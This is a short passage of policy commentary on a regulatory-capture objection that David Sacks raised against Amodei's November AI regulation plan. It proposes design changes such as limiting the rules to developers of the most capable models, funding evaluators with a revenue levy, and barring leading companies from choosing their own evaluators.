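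David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", repeating his charge from September. Legislators could partly answer that objection by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models and paying for the evaluators with a levy on revenue instead of a flat fee. They could also bar the leading companies from choosing their own evaluators or writing the tests. A company that supported the law only to burden smaller competitors would then have less reason to support it.
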